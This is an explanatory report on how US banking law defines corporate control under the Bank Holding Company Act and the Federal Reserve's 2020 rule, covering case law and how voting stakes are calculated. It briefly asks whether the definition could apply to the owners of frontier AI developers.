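# How US banking law defines control of a company, and whether the definition would work for frontier AI developers

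## What a bank holding company is and why control matters

A bank holding company is a company that controls a bank or another bank holding company. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, regulates these companies under the *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956* ("the Act"). The Act defines control in three ways: a fixed share of the votes, power over the election of most of the directors, and an open-ended test of "controlling influence". In 2020 the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors ("the Board"), which applies the Act, adopted a rule that set numerical thresholds for the third. Control matters because a company that meets the definition takes on duties that extend to its whole business, while a company that falls just short has no more duties under the Act than any other shareholder.

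A bank holding company usually owns the shares of a bank, which remains a separate legal entity, and may also own other financial businesses. When holding companies own one another in a chain, the one at the top is called the "top-tier" company. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Holding Companies* (2024) traces the form to old limits on branches. Until 1927 a national bank could have only one branch, and no bank could operate across state lines, but a company could own several banks in several states. It could also own commercial businesses that a bank could not. The limits on branches are gone, but the share of US banks owned by holding companies rose from 34 percent in 1980 to 87 percent in 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation*, there were 3,747 holding companies at the end of 2024, of which 3,362 were top-tier. Together they held about 95 percent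 of all insured commercial bank assets. Most are small, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* lists eight US banking groups as globally systemically important.

The law regulates a bank's parent company as well as the bank because the parent could exploit what economists call the safety net. The government insures a bank's deposits, and the Federal Reserve lends to banks that run short of cash. Both make it cheaper and safer for a bank to borrow from the public. An unregulated parent could use that cheap money for its other businesses, or weaken the bank to support them, and the insurance fund would bear part of the loss. According to the Congressional Research Service, holding company regulation is meant to prevent both.

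### What follows from control

The Act's one-line definition of a bank holding company depends on three terms, "company", "bank" and "control". "Company" covers corporations, partnerships and most trusts, but not individuals. A person who owns a bank outright is therefore not a bank holding company, but that person's corporation would be one if it held the same shares. "Bank" means an institution that has federal deposit insurance, or one that both takes deposits payable on demand and makes commercial loans, with a list of exceptions. The exceptions include certain state-chartered industrial loan companies, which a commercial firm can therefore own without coming under the Act. Most of the argument has been about the meaning of "control".

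No one may take any step that makes a company a bank holding company without the Federal Reserve Board's prior approval. The *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956* requires the Board to consider competition, the finances and management of the companies and banks concerned, the needs of the community, the applicant's record of combating money laundering, and the risk to the financial system. In reviewing management, the Board must consider the competence, experience and integrity of officers, directors and principal shareholders. It must also reject an applicant that does not give adequate assurances that it will provide the information needed to enforce the Act.

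Once approved, the company has 180 days to register. From then on, the Board may require reports under oath on the company's financial condition, its systems for controlling risk and its dealings with its bank. The Board may also examine the company and each of its subsidiaries, but if a subsidiary has another regulator, the Board must rely on that regulator's work as far as possible.

Control also brings financial obligations. Holding companies with more than $3 billion in assets must meet the same capital requirements as banks, measured across the whole group. (Capital is the part of a company's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first.) Large groups must also follow liquidity rules, which require them to keep enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a run of withdrawals. Every holding company must serve as a "source of strength" for its bank, meaning it must be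 able to put in funds if the bank gets into distress. A controlling company may therefore have to put in more money after buying its shares, while an ordinary shareholder can lose only what it paid for them.

The limits on other business are the main deterrent for most investors from outside finance. Suppose a car maker, with the Board's approval, bought 30 percent of the voting shares of a small bank. Bank holding companies may not make cars, so it would have two years to stop making them or give up control of the bank. The Board can extend the period by a year at a time, for at most three more years. A holding company may keep up to 5 percent of the voting shares of any other company, and may engage in activities that the Board has found to be closely related to banking. One that qualifies as a "financial holding company" may also go into securities, insurance and other financial business.

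The Act and related statutes also limit dealings inside the group. An affiliate of a bank is any company that controls the bank, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Restrictions on loans and sales between a bank and its affiliates limit the bank's exposure to their risks and stop it from subsidising them. A bank also may not require customers to buy another product from the group in order to get one of its own. If a nonbank activity or subsidiary becomes a serious risk to the bank, the Board can, after a hearing, order the company to end it or give up the bank, normally within 120 days.

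The same definition of control also applies when a bank holding company invests in a company that isn't a bank. If its stake in a software start-up amounts to control, for example, the start-up becomes its subsidiary and can only do business that the Act allows.

These consequences last as long as the company has control. When the Federal Reserve Board consulted on the rule *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), some commenters argued that control under the Bank Holding Company Act brings a "permanent regulatory status", with limits on activities, periodic examinations, regular reports and a fresh approval for each major transaction. They contrasted this with the Change in Bank Control Act, a separate statute under which a buyer of bank shares files a single notice. "Permanent" slightly overstates it, since a company can end the status by selling its shares. But a holding company needs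 the Board's permission to acquire more than 5 percent of the voting shares of another bank, and a successor company inherits the status.

The requirements a bank holding company faces depend on its size and on policy, both of which change. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reports that the Federal Reserve is reorganising its supervision into five regions and plans to raise the size at which tougher standards begin. Such changes affect what a holding company has to do, but not which companies count as holding companies.

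### The two purposes

The Board has interpreted control in light of two purposes it finds in the Act. The first is to make sure that any company taking control of a bank is financially sound and well enough managed to use that control safely. The second is to keep banking separate from commerce, so that companies with commercial interests do not control banks and banking groups do not run commercial businesses.

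Most of the consequences above serve one of these two purposes. Approval, examinations, capital rules and the duty to support the bank are meant to ensure that the owner is fit. The limits on other business keep banking and commerce separate. The worry behind that separation is that a bank with a commercial parent might lend too easily to the parent's customers and refuse the parent's competitors. The Act reflects this worry in an exemption for some older holding companies. One ground for granting it is that the bank is so small relative to its owner and its market that the owner's other interests are unlikely to influence its decisions to grant or deny credit.

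The Act's long title mentions controlling the expansion of holding companies and making them divest their nonbanking interests, which fits the second purpose better than the first. The Congressional Research Service's longer list of present-day goals adds preventing monopoly and, for large groups, containing risk to the financial system. But the two purposes named by the Board have shaped the reading of control, and both tend to favour a broad one, because an owner who is unfit or has a conflict of interest can do damage with well under half the votes.

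Commenters on the Federal Reserve Board's 2020 rule disagreed about how broadly to define control. Where the line falls matters because a company barely over it faces much the same consequences as one that owns every share. Many commenters thought the Board's thresholds were too low. They argued that Congress had meant to catch only "actual control", and that low thresholds would keep capital out of banks and keep banks from investing in young technology companies, with no benefit to the public. A few opposed loosening the standard. They thought the existing approach worked, and at least one feared that a looser standard would let companies gain influence over banks without the appropriate regulation. The Board stood by its historical practice, made what it described as targeted adjustments, and expected no major effect on the industry.

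### Shares, directors and other terms

The tests use terms from company law. A corporation divides its ownership into shares and may issue several classes, each with its own rights. Holders of common stock usually elect the directors and are paid last. Holders of preferred stock are paid before them, both when the company pays dividends and if it is wound up. In large listed companies, preferred stock often carries no vote, or a vote only on changes that would hurt that class. In start-ups funded by venture capital, its holders usually do vote. Nonvoting stock gives its holder a share of the profits but no say in who runs the company.

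A shareholder's share of the votes can differ from their share of the company. For example, a company might have 80 shares that carry one vote each and 20 founders' shares that carry ten. If all the shares have the same economic value, the founders own 20 percent of the company but cast 200 of the 280 votes, or about 71 percent. A definition of control that counted only money would miss the founders, and one that counted only votes would miss an investor who had put up most of the capital in return for nonvoting stock.

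Some financial instruments let their holder acquire voting shares later. A convertible instrument is typically a loan or a preferred share that the holder can exchange for another class of stock at a set rate. Options and warrants are rights to buy shares at a set price. Someone who holds these instruments may have no votes now but could soon have a fifth of them, so a definition of control has to cover how to treat votes the holder doesn't have yet.

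Shareholders seldom run a company themselves. They elect a board of directors, which traditionally makes the strategic decisions and sets the main policies. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, to manage the business from day to day. The Federal Reserve considers the election of directors among the most important matters on which shareholders vote. Many shareholders vote by proxy, which means they authorise someone else to cast their votes, so a shareholder who wants to change the board may campaign for other shareholders' proxies.

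The 2020 rule calls the company that may have control the "first company" and the company it may control the "second company". This report calls them the "investor" and the "target", which are easier to follow, though "target" here does not imply a takeover. In the typical case, an investor buys a large minority stake and, to protect it, also asks for a seat on the target's board of directors, a veto over certain decisions or a commercial contract. Each of these may be harmless alone, but the Federal Reserve Board has to judge the relationship as a whole.

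### Where the 2020 rule applies

Federal banking law contains several definitions of control, and the 2020 rule governs only those in the Bank Holding Company Act and the Home Owners' Loan Act, which covers companies that own savings associations. The rule does not cover the Change in Bank Control Act, Regulation W, which governs transactions between a bank and its affiliates, or Regulation O, which limits a bank's loans to its own insiders. Some commenters asked for a single definition, but the Board replied that each regulation comes from a different provision of law and addresses a different concern. Regulation O shows how much the results can differ. The statute behind it uses almost the same three tests as the Bank Holding Company Act, and its aim, according to the Federal Reserve's *Loans to Executive Officers, Directors, and Principal Shareholders of Member Banks* (2026), is to protect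 banks from self-dealing. Yet Regulation O presumes control when a shareholder has more than 10 percent of a company's votes and is also its largest shareholder. The Federal Reserve observes that, as index funds have grown, this presumption has come to cover many companies in which fund managers hold shares. The 2026 proposal would give passive funds some relief. *Federal Reserve Board Proposes to Modernize Regulation O Insider Lending Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cullen and Dykman, lists as one condition that the fund group trigger none of the 2020 rule's presumptions of control over a regulated company.

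The bank definition also interests people asking who should be allowed to control a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Rules that bind only the developer don't cover the companies that control it, much as bank rules once didn't cover banks' owners. A law that set conditions for those companies would have to define control and decide how to treat investors that hold large minority stakes and also do business with the developer. The Act's first purpose, ensuring that owners are fit, has an obvious counterpart in AI. Its second purpose, separating banking from commerce, is harder to apply because frontier developers are themselves commercial businesses.

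## The three tests in the statute

The Act defines control in a single sentence, section 2(a)(2), which lists three alternatives. As the Federal Reserve prints it, a company controls a bank, or any other company, if it meets one of these tests:

- The voting test: the company has at least 25 percent of any class of the target's voting securities. It may own the shares, control them or merely have the power to vote them, whether by itself or "acting through one or more other persons".
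- The director test: the company controls, in any manner, the election of a majority of the target's directors or trustees.
- The controlling-influence test: the Board finds, "after notice and opportunity for hearing", that the company exercises a controlling influence, direct or indirect, over the target's management or policies.

The voting and director tests apply without any decision by a regulator. A company that reaches 25 percent of a class of voting securities has control from that day, even if the Board doesn't know about the holding. Under the controlling-influence test, a company has control only if the Board finds that it does, after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard.

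### Twenty-five percent of any class

The 25 percent threshold applies to each class of voting securities separately. Suppose a bank has 900 class A shares, whose holders elect eight directors, and 100 class B shares, whose holders elect a ninth. A company that buys 25 class B shares controls the bank under the statute, although it owns only 2.5 percent of the bank's stock and can't elect even the ninth director on its own. The company can't avoid this result by proving that it is powerless, because the voting test is a definition and not a rebuttable presumption.

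The Act counts shares that a company has the power to vote, even if it doesn't own them, and shares that others hold for it. Shares that a subsidiary holds count as its parent's. Shares that trustees hold for the benefit of a company, its shareholders or its employees count as the company's, unless the Board decides that this would be inappropriate in the circumstances. The Federal Reserve's *Board Rulings and Staff Opinions Interpreting Regulation Y*, a collection of short rulings on the Board's main regulation under the Act, includes a 1974 opinion on a company that had signed a contract to buy a bank's shares. The seller had agreed to vote the shares as the company directed, so the staff treated the company as already controlling them. The company could then complete the purchase without asking for approval.

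More often the rule works against the investor. Judge Barksdale (1997), in *Interamericas Investments, Ltd. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, described an attempt to get around it. In 1985 a group of mostly Mexican investors wanted to buy a small bank in Conroe, Texas. Their lawyer told them that the Board would not approve foreign control. They formed a company in the Cayman Islands, Interamericas Investments, and recruited Conroe residents to hold the bank's shares in their own names. The residents bought the shares with loans from a Houston bank. The investors' deposits fully secured these loans, so most of the residents put in no money. A voting trust, which hands shareholders' votes to a trustee, gave the lawyer the right to vote the residents' shares for ten years.

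The lawyer and the residents together held about 80 percent of the bank. The Board found that the residents were owners in name only and that the lawyer was acting for Interamericas, which therefore controlled the bank without having applied for approval. It fined the company $1 million and one of the organisers, Peter Ulrich, $10,000. The appeals court upheld both fines and rejected a defence based on a later agreement that put the lawyer's shares in escrow. The agreement barred the lawyer and Ulrich from voting the shares until the Board approved their transfer, but Ulrich could waive this requirement, and the two men could still vote the shares if they acted together.

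Under the voting test, a target can have more than one controller. If four companies each held 25 percent of a bank's only class of shares, all four would be bank holding companies. A company with 25 percent would be one even if a single owner held all the other shares and could outvote it every time. Some commenters on the 2020 rule asked the Federal Reserve to presume that smaller holders lack control when somebody else has a majority. It declined because it thought such exceptions would complicate the rule, and it read the Act as allowing several companies to control one target even when one of them has most of the votes. It also worried that if control depended on who else owned shares, an investor's status could change without the investor doing anything.

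The Act exempts some holders who have enough votes for control but are unlikely to want it. A bank that holds shares as a trustee is exempt unless it has sole discretion over how to vote them. A securities firm may hold shares for as long as it reasonably takes to sell them to the public. A company formed only to solicit proxies doesn't become a bank holding company by collecting them. A lender that takes shares in settlement of a debt has two years to sell them, and the Board can extend that period by up to three more years.

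### Most of the directors

The director test sets no minimum percentage of votes. The words "in any manner" extend it to contracts, proxies and special shares as well as ordinary voting power. Suppose a company holds 15 percent of a bank's votes, and the founders have promised to vote for its candidates for five of the nine board seats. The company meets the test even if those five directors later act independently, because the test concerns only who controls the election.

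Under a separate provision, section 2(a)(4), a company can be held to have had control only if, at the time in question, it had at least 5 percent of any class of the target's voting securities or the Board had already found control in a controlling-influence proceeding. This limit does not apply in a controlling-influence proceeding itself. A company that chose most of a bank's directors under a contract, but held no voting securities, would meet the words of the director test, but the Board would have to prove a controlling influence before it could enforce the Act against that company.

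### Which owners count as companies

All three tests apply only to a "company", which the Act defines as any corporation, partnership, business trust, association or similar organisation. The definition also covers any other trust, unless the trust's own terms require it to end within 25 years, or within 21 years and ten months of the death of people who were alive when it took effect. A family trust that will end after the grandchildren inherit can therefore own a bank without becoming a bank holding company. The exception doesn't cover perpetual trusts, or business trusts of any duration.

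The definition excludes any corporation in which the United States or a state owns most of the shares. It also excludes a "qualified family partnership", whose partners must all be relatives or trusts for relatives. To qualify, the partnership must control no more than one registered bank holding company, run no business, owe no debt, and agree to let the Board examine it.

Individuals are not companies, but the Board can still punish them under the Bank Holding Company Act for taking part in a company's violation, as it did Ulrich. The Home Owners' Loan Act, the parallel statute for owners of savings associations, is broader because its definition of control applies to individuals as well as companies, as the Federal Reserve notes. The Home Owners' Loan Act also treats every general partner as controlling the partnership, every trustee as controlling the trust, and anyone who has contributed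 more than 25 percent of a company's capital as controlling the company. Its voting test is slightly narrower, because it requires more than 25 percent of the votes, while exactly 25 percent is enough under the Bank Holding Company Act.

### From two tests to three

The 1956 Act had only the voting and director tests, along with a provision, which lasted until 1966, on shares that trustees held for a company's shareholders. It applied these tests only to companies with two or more banks, so a company with a single bank could own any other business. Congress brought one-bank companies under the Act in 1970. In *Patagonia Corporation v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, Judge Ely (1975) found in the committee reports that Congress had seen little sign of serious anticompetitive conduct by existing one-bank companies and was mainly concerned about how companies might use the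 one-bank structure in future. Congress therefore let many of these companies keep the businesses they already had.

The 1970 amendments also applied the 25 percent line to "any class" of voting securities and added the controlling-influence test. Under the two fixed tests alone, a company could buy 24.9 percent of a bank, choose just under half of its directors and run the bank without legally controlling it. According to the Federal Reserve, Congress was concerned that companies would build investments below the fixed lines while keeping the power "to direct or cause the direction of the management or policies" of a bank. Congress acted at the request of the Board and other regulators.

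The law firm Davis Polk's *Comment Letter on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Control and Divestiture* (2019) collects statements in which supporters of the new test described it as a test of actual control. James Robertson, then the Board's vice chairman, told a House committee that the test would let the Board determine "actual control, on the basis of pragmatism". Asked how the Board would treat a company with less than 25 percent, he said the Board would have to hold hearings and establish that there was "in reality control". Thomas Ashley, the congressman who introduced the provision, and Wright Patman, who chaired the committee, also spoke of actual control.

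### How much influence is controlling

The Board now requires much less. In its view, an investor can have a controlling influence without dominating the target, or even being able to decide the outcome of an important question. The Board supports this with a line of cases that starts outside banking. In *Detroit Edison v. SEC* (1941), a federal appeals court interpreted the same phrase in the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which regulated the owners of electricity and gas companies. As the Federal Reserve quotes it, the court held that those with a controlling influence need not "be able to carry their point", and that their influence can be effective without fully achieving its purpose. On this reading, an investor whose objections regularly make a bank's managers weaken their plans could have a controlling influence, even if it never gets everything it wants.

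The Board takes that quotation from its own *Patagonia* order of 1977. The case was unusual because the investor wanted the Board to find that it had control. The 1970 amendments allowed companies like Patagonia, an Arizona company with one bank, to keep a nonbanking business if they had been in it, directly or through a subsidiary, since 30 June 1968. On that date, Patagonia owned 20.005 percent of Pima, a savings and loan association, and three of Pima's fifteen directors represented Patagonia. Patagonia later bought the rest of Pima. It argued that its influence had already made Pima a subsidiary in 1968. The Board disagreed and ordered Patagonia to sell everything above the original 20.005 percent.

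At first the Board argued that the controlling-influence test was a tool for regulators and that a company couldn't use it to claim a benefit. Ely rejected this argument in 1975, since the Act defines "subsidiary" once for all purposes, and sent the case back. The Federal Reserve then issued its *Determination made that Patagonia Corporation is not indefinitely grandfathered* (1977). Patagonia had cited utility and securities cases in which unused power was enough for a controlling influence. According to Davis Polk, which quotes the order at length, the Board replied that the utility and securities laws had a different purpose. The question under those laws was whether an investor's influence was large enough for the public to need information and protection, while the question under the Bank Holding Company Act was whether one company was so involved in another that it was in effect engaged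 in the other's business. The Board found no direct evidence that Patagonia had exercised a controlling influence.

The *Detroit Edison* passage was therefore part of an argument that the Board considered and rejected. Davis Polk suggests that the later misreading was an honest mistake. The original printed order clearly sets the passage out as a quotation, but a widely used electronic version does not.

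The Board took the same strict view in a 1982 letter. Cavendes, a Venezuelan company, was about to hold 24.99 percent of Florida National Banks, which would make it the largest shareholder. It wanted seats on the board of directors and had already fought the management in court and through a proxy campaign. Florida National asked the Board to find a controlling influence. The Board refused because Cavendes had tried to sway the management and failed, and its need to go to court was a sign that it lacked control.

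The other main authority for the present reading is a remark in *Interamericas* that "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank" can trigger the Act. The Board quotes it in a passage on controlling influence, as a statement of what control requires. But Barksdale made the remark right after setting out the voting test. The investors had argued that the Board should have applied the controlling-influence test, and the court answered that it did not need to consider that test because they had broken the Act anyway. The remark fairly describes the voting test, which covers a 25 percent holder who has never interfered. It does not establish how much influence a 12 percent holder needs to have control.

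In practice the Board has judged controlling influence from a combination of facts: the investor's share of the votes and of the total equity, its representatives on the target's board of directors, its contractual rights, its business with the target, and whether other large shareholders could resist the investor. The Board published a few presumptions in 1971, revised them in 1984, and issued policy statements in 1982 and 2008. Much of the rest of its practice was known mainly to Federal Reserve staff and specialist lawyers. Randal Quarles, the Board's vice chair for supervision when it proposed the 2020 rule, joked that investors had to consult a few people trained in "the subtle hermeneutics of Federal Reserve lore". In the 2020 rule, the Board wrote down most of that practice as presumptions, many of which depend on the size of the voting stake.

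### The control proceeding

The presumptions have their formal effect in a proceeding that Federal Reserve regulations set out step by step. It begins when the Board issues a preliminary determination that an investor has the power to exercise a controlling influence over a target. The Board has sole discretion over whether to do this, but it must send the investor a statement of the facts it relied on. The investor then has 30 calendar days, or longer if the Board agrees, to respond in one of three ways:

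1. It can accept the determination and submit a plan to end the control relationship promptly.
2. It can accept the determination and apply for the Board's approval to keep the relationship, with all the duties that follow.
3. It can contest the determination, explain why it doesn't have control, and ask for a hearing if it wants one.

An investor that doesn't answer in time loses the right to submit more information or request a hearing. An investor that contests the determination must submit its evidence in writing. The evidence can include a description of every current and proposed relationship with the target, copies of the agreements, and an argument that the relationships don't amount to control.

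The Board must order a hearing or another suitable proceeding if the investor asks for one and important facts are in dispute. If the two sides disagree only about what the facts mean, the Board can decide without one. At a hearing, the presumptions apply in accordance with the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under Rule 301, an investor that triggers a presumption of control must produce evidence against it, but the burden of persuasion doesn't shift, so the investor doesn't have to prove that it lacks control.

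After considering the evidence, the Board issues a final order. If it finds a controlling influence, it can direct the investor to end the relationship or apply for approval to keep it. The investor can challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The Board may also find control on facts that match none of its presumptions, although the Federal Reserve says it generally doesn't expect to.

A company that crosses the 25 percent line without approval gets no such warning, because it is already breaking the law. When Barksdale wrote, the Act allowed a penalty of up to $25,000 for each day of a violation. The court held that the Board doesn't need to show that the company knew it was doing wrong, and that good faith can only reduce the penalty. It also treated unapproved control as a continuing violation, so the Board could still penalize Interamericas even though the company had bought the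 bank more than five years before the Board brought charges.

### Small holders and the presumptions of noncontrol

In a controlling-influence proceeding, the Act presumes that a company with less than 5 percent of any class of voting securities does not have control. The Board can rebut this presumption with evidence. The 2020 rule extends the presumption to a company that has less than 10 percent of every class and triggers none of the presumptions of control. The Board explained that, in its experience, an investor below 10 percent is unlikely to have a controlling influence unless there are other signs of control.

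An investor with 8 percent of the votes and no other ties to a bank is therefore presumed not to control it. There is no presumption either way for an investor with 18 percent and no other ties, although the Board is unlikely to pursue a finding of control. Some commenters wanted the Board to protect every investor that triggered no presumption of control, whatever the size of its stake. The Board refused because this would have gone far beyond the Act and its own experience.

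The two sets of presumptions can conflict. Suppose a company has 3 percent of a bank's votes and a contract to run the bank's operations. The Act presumes that the company doesn't control the bank, but the 2020 rule presumes that it does, because of the contract. Commenters raised this problem for holders below 5 percent, and the Board adopted its proposal unchanged. Since a regulation can't override a statute, the better view is that the Board would have to prove control from the contract itself, without relying on the rule's presumption. That should not be hard if the company actually runs the bank. The Home Owners' Loan Act has no 5 percent presumption, so it doesn't create this conflict.

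### Whether Congress meant the test to reach this far

Davis Polk supported much of the 2020 rule but argued that its legal foundation was wrong, because Congress had meant the controlling-influence test to cover only "actual control". By this the firm meant the ability to prevail when a decision needs a majority, not complete domination, which even a majority owner may lack. The phrase "actual control" conflates two issues: whether an investor's unused power counts, and how strong the power has to be.

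The firm's position on unused power relies on the Act's wording, under which a company has control if it "exercises" a controlling influence. The Board used that word in its 1971 regulation, and it required actual exercise in both *Patagonia* and the Cavendes letter. In 1984 it changed the regulation to "the power to exercise". It cited *Patagonia* for the view that the difference was only semantic, though *Patagonia* had decided that power alone was not enough.

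The Board nevertheless has the stronger argument on this point. The Act defines a "subsidiary" as a company over which a bank holding company "has the power" to exercise a controlling influence, and Ely found that Congress added those words to make the two definitions match. The Board also gave a practical reason in 1984, which was that it has to decide before a purchase whether the buyer would gain a controlling influence. A company needs approval before it becomes a bank holding company, and an investor can't have exercised influence through shares it hasn't yet bought.

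The Board's case is weaker on how strong the power must be. Robertson, Ashley and Patman all described something close to real command of a bank. Even the phrase the Board quotes from the 1969 hearings refers to the power to "direct" management or policies, which is more than the power to affect them. The Board also cites two decisions, *Patagonia* and *Interamericas*, for a low threshold, but neither supports one. When it adopted the final rule, the Board replied in general terms that its historical practice was consistent with the statutes, their legislative history and the case law, and it kept both citations.

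The Act's wording and structure give the Board some better arguments. Congress wrote "controlling influence", not just "control", and influence ordinarily means something less than command. The voting test also covers shareholders who can't command the company. Under a common rule of interpretation, a general phrase in a list takes its meaning from the specific items beside it, which suggests that a controlling influence might be no stronger than a 25 percent shareholder's. Davis Polk answers that the specific items support opposite readings, since a company that elects most of the directors normally has actual control. That answer weakens the Board's argument but doesn't prove the firm's own. Congress may have chosen 25 percent because it is easy to apply, and the number alone doesn't show how an open-ended test should work.

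Under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision of 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law that it administered, so for 40 years any ambiguity in the Act would have favoured the Board. In *Interamericas*, Barksdale applied *Chevron* to the Board's reading of the Act, but on the question of continuing violations, not the meaning of controlling influence. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law was passed and has held it ever since.

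The Board's reading does poorly by that standard. Its earliest interpretations, from 1971 to 1982, support Davis Polk's reading, and its present one dates from 1984. A court today might treat the present interpretation much as Ely's court treated the Board's view in 1975, nine years before *Chevron*. That court gave the Board's view weight but found that the text contradicted it.

However, *Loper Bright* does not make the 2020 rule invalid. Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain good law, and the voting and director tests never depended on deference. Congress also gave the Board the job of finding a controlling influence, and *Loper Bright* lets an agency keep the discretion that a statute gives it, within limits set by the courts. Courts are also likely to keep accepting the Board's factual findings when substantial evidence supports them, as the court did in *Interamericas*.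 A challenge would have the best chance against a presumption that infers control from weak facts, such as 15 percent of the votes combined with business worth 2 percent of the target's revenue. It would have much less chance against the presumption for an investor that runs the target under a management contract, because that arrangement would probably amount to control even on Davis Polk's reading.

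## How voting stakes are counted

The 25 percent test and many of the 2020 rule's presumptions depend on the investor's percentage of a class of the target's voting securities. The Board's Regulation Y sets out how to calculate this percentage. The result is often higher than the percentage of shares the investor owns, because options count as if the investor had already exercised them, and some shares that belong to other people also count. An investor that owns 4 percent of a bank can therefore be counted as holding 25 percent, which gives it control under the rules.

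The current method took effect on 30 September 2020. The Federal Reserve Board (2020) had delayed it by six months so that institutions could focus on economic conditions that spring. The parallel rule for owners of savings associations, eCFR's *§ 238.9 Control over securities*, has the same wording on options and convertible instruments.

### Voting and nonvoting securities

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 225.2 Definitions* (2021), a share or partnership interest is a voting security if it entitles its holder to vote for or select directors, trustees, partners or people with a similar role. It is also a voting security if it entitles its holder to vote on or direct the company's operations or other significant policies. The security's name doesn't matter, so common stock can be nonvoting and preferred stock can be voting. If a bank's preferred shareholders could vote each year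 on its lending plan, their shares would be voting securities even if they had no say in choosing directors.

A security is nonvoting only if it is essentially a passive investment or a way of financing the company, and gives no right to choose directors. It may still carry some protective votes, of the kind that company statutes customarily give to holders whose own rights are under threat. The regulation gives four examples:

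- issuing more securities that rank ahead of the holder's own
- changing the terms of the holder's security
- dissolving the company
- paying dividends while the company is behind on its preferred dividends

A nonvoting preferred shareholder may vote against a new class of stock that would rank ahead of its own, but may not vote on who becomes chief executive.

In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business and the limited partners mostly supply money. Under the 2020 rule, limited partners' interests still count as nonvoting even if they can vote to remove a general partner for cause, to replace one who has been removed or is incapacitated, and to continue or dissolve the partnership after a removal. Members of a limited liability company may have the same votes over its managing member. Shearman & Sterling's *Federal Reserve Board Adopts Final Control Regulation* (2020)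 describes the vote to replace a general partner for cause as the only real change to the definition. The exception doesn't cover a right to dismiss the general partner without cause, because that would give limited partners influence over every decision the general partner made.

Some commenters asked the Federal Reserve Board to treat whole categories of securities as nonvoting, including limited partnership interests and units in real estate investment trusts. The Board refused because investors could then have evaded the rule by attaching real voting power to a security in an exempt category.

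The distinction between voting and nonvoting equity is useful to investors because the Act sets no express limit on nonvoting holdings. When the Federal Reserve proposed the rule in 2019, it accepted that nonvoting equity gives investors less influence because it generally gives them no part in choosing directors. A very large nonvoting stake can still lead to a presumption of control under a separate calculation of total equity.

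### What makes a class

The 25 percent test applies to each class of shares separately, so an investor's percentage can depend on which shares count as one class. Shares in the same company belong to one class if their holders vote together on everything except protective matters, even if the shares differ in dividends or in who gets paid first when the company closes.

Suppose a bank has 80 million common shares and 20 million preferred shares, and all of them vote together as a single class. An investor with 6 million of the preferred shares has 6 percent of that class. If the preferred shareholders also have the right to elect one director by themselves, the preferred shares form their own class, and the same investor has 30 percent of it, which is control under the statute. Start-ups often let each round of investors elect its own director, so an investor with a small share of the whole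 company can still count as controlling it.

Regulation Y excludes shares owned by the US government from the "outstanding shares" on which it bases the 25 percent test. If the government held 20 million of a bank's 100 million shares, a company with another 20 million would have 20 million of the remaining 80 million, or 25 percent.

According to Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve proposes comprehensive modernization of Regulation O* (2026), the Board's proposal on insider lending would add Regulation Y's definition of a class to Regulation O. The Board also asked whether Regulation O should adopt Regulation Y's whole approach to control.

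### Shares or votes, whichever is higher

Within a class, the investor's percentage is the higher of two fractions:

- the number of shares the investor controls, divided by the number outstanding
- the number of votes the investor can cast, divided by the total that all holders can cast

The percentage of shares and the percentage of votes are equal when every share has one vote. They differ in the earlier example of founders who own 20 of a company's 100 shares but cast 71 percent of the votes. If all the shares vote together as one class, the founders' stake is counted as 71 percent. An outside company with 25 of the ordinary, one-vote shares has only 8.9 percent of the votes, but its stake is counted as 25 percent, so it has control.

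Commenters objected to results like the second one and asked the Board to count only votes. The Board replied that using both fractions fits the Act's text, its legislative history and the Board's own precedents, and prevents evasion through shares with unequal votes. The text does support the Board, since owning 25 percent of a class is enough for control even without 25 percent of the votes. But the first fraction is a crude measure of influence, because an outsider with 8.9 percent of the votes can't outvote founders with 71 percent.

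Because of the share count, a voting cap also can't keep an investor below a threshold. If a company's charter barred any shareholder from casting more than 9.9 percent of the votes, an investor with 30 percent of the shares would still count as having 30 percent.

### Options, warrants and convertibles

The look-through applies to any instrument that can turn into a voting security. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 225.9*, the holder of an option, warrant or convertible instrument already controls every share it could get by using it. The calculation adds those shares both to the investor's holding and to the total:

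percentage = (shares held + shares obtainable) ÷ (shares outstanding + shares obtainable)

An investor that holds 4 million of a bank's 100 million shares has 4 percent, and the Act presumes that it does not control the bank. If it also holds warrants to buy 8 million new shares, its stake counts as 12 million out of 108 million, or 11.1 percent. That puts it above 10 percent, where it loses the presumption of noncontrol and faces tighter limits on its other ties to the bank. Starting from 4 million shares, it would reach 10 percent with warrants for about 6.7 million new shares and 25 percent with warrants for 28 million.

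The rule generally calculates an investor's percentage as if no one else exercised their instruments. If other investors held warrants for 30 million shares and everyone exercised their warrants, the first investor would hold 12 million of 138 million shares, or 8.7 percent, but its percentage under the rule would still be 11.1. The only exception is for instruments whose terms require all holders to exercise together. If these warrants had such terms, the figure would be 8.7.

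Some instruments convert into a number of shares that varies with the share price or another measure. The investor is treated as controlling the largest number it could ever get. Suppose an investor holds a $50 million note that converts at the market price, but never at less than $5 a share, and the bank has 100 million shares trading at $25. Converting today would produce 2 million shares, or about 2 percent of the total after conversion. Under the rule, however, the investor controls the 10 million shares it would get at $5, or 9.1 percent. Without a minimum price, the number of shares would have no upper limit, so an investor that wants to stay below a threshold needs a minimum price in the note.

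Many commenters thought this counted votes that investors might never have. Some wanted no look-through. Others wanted to limit it to instruments the holder could freely exercise within 60 days, or to options that were "in the money", meaning that the shares were worth more than the price the holder would pay for them. They also wanted to leave out instruments that depended on a remote event or a condition outside the holder's control.

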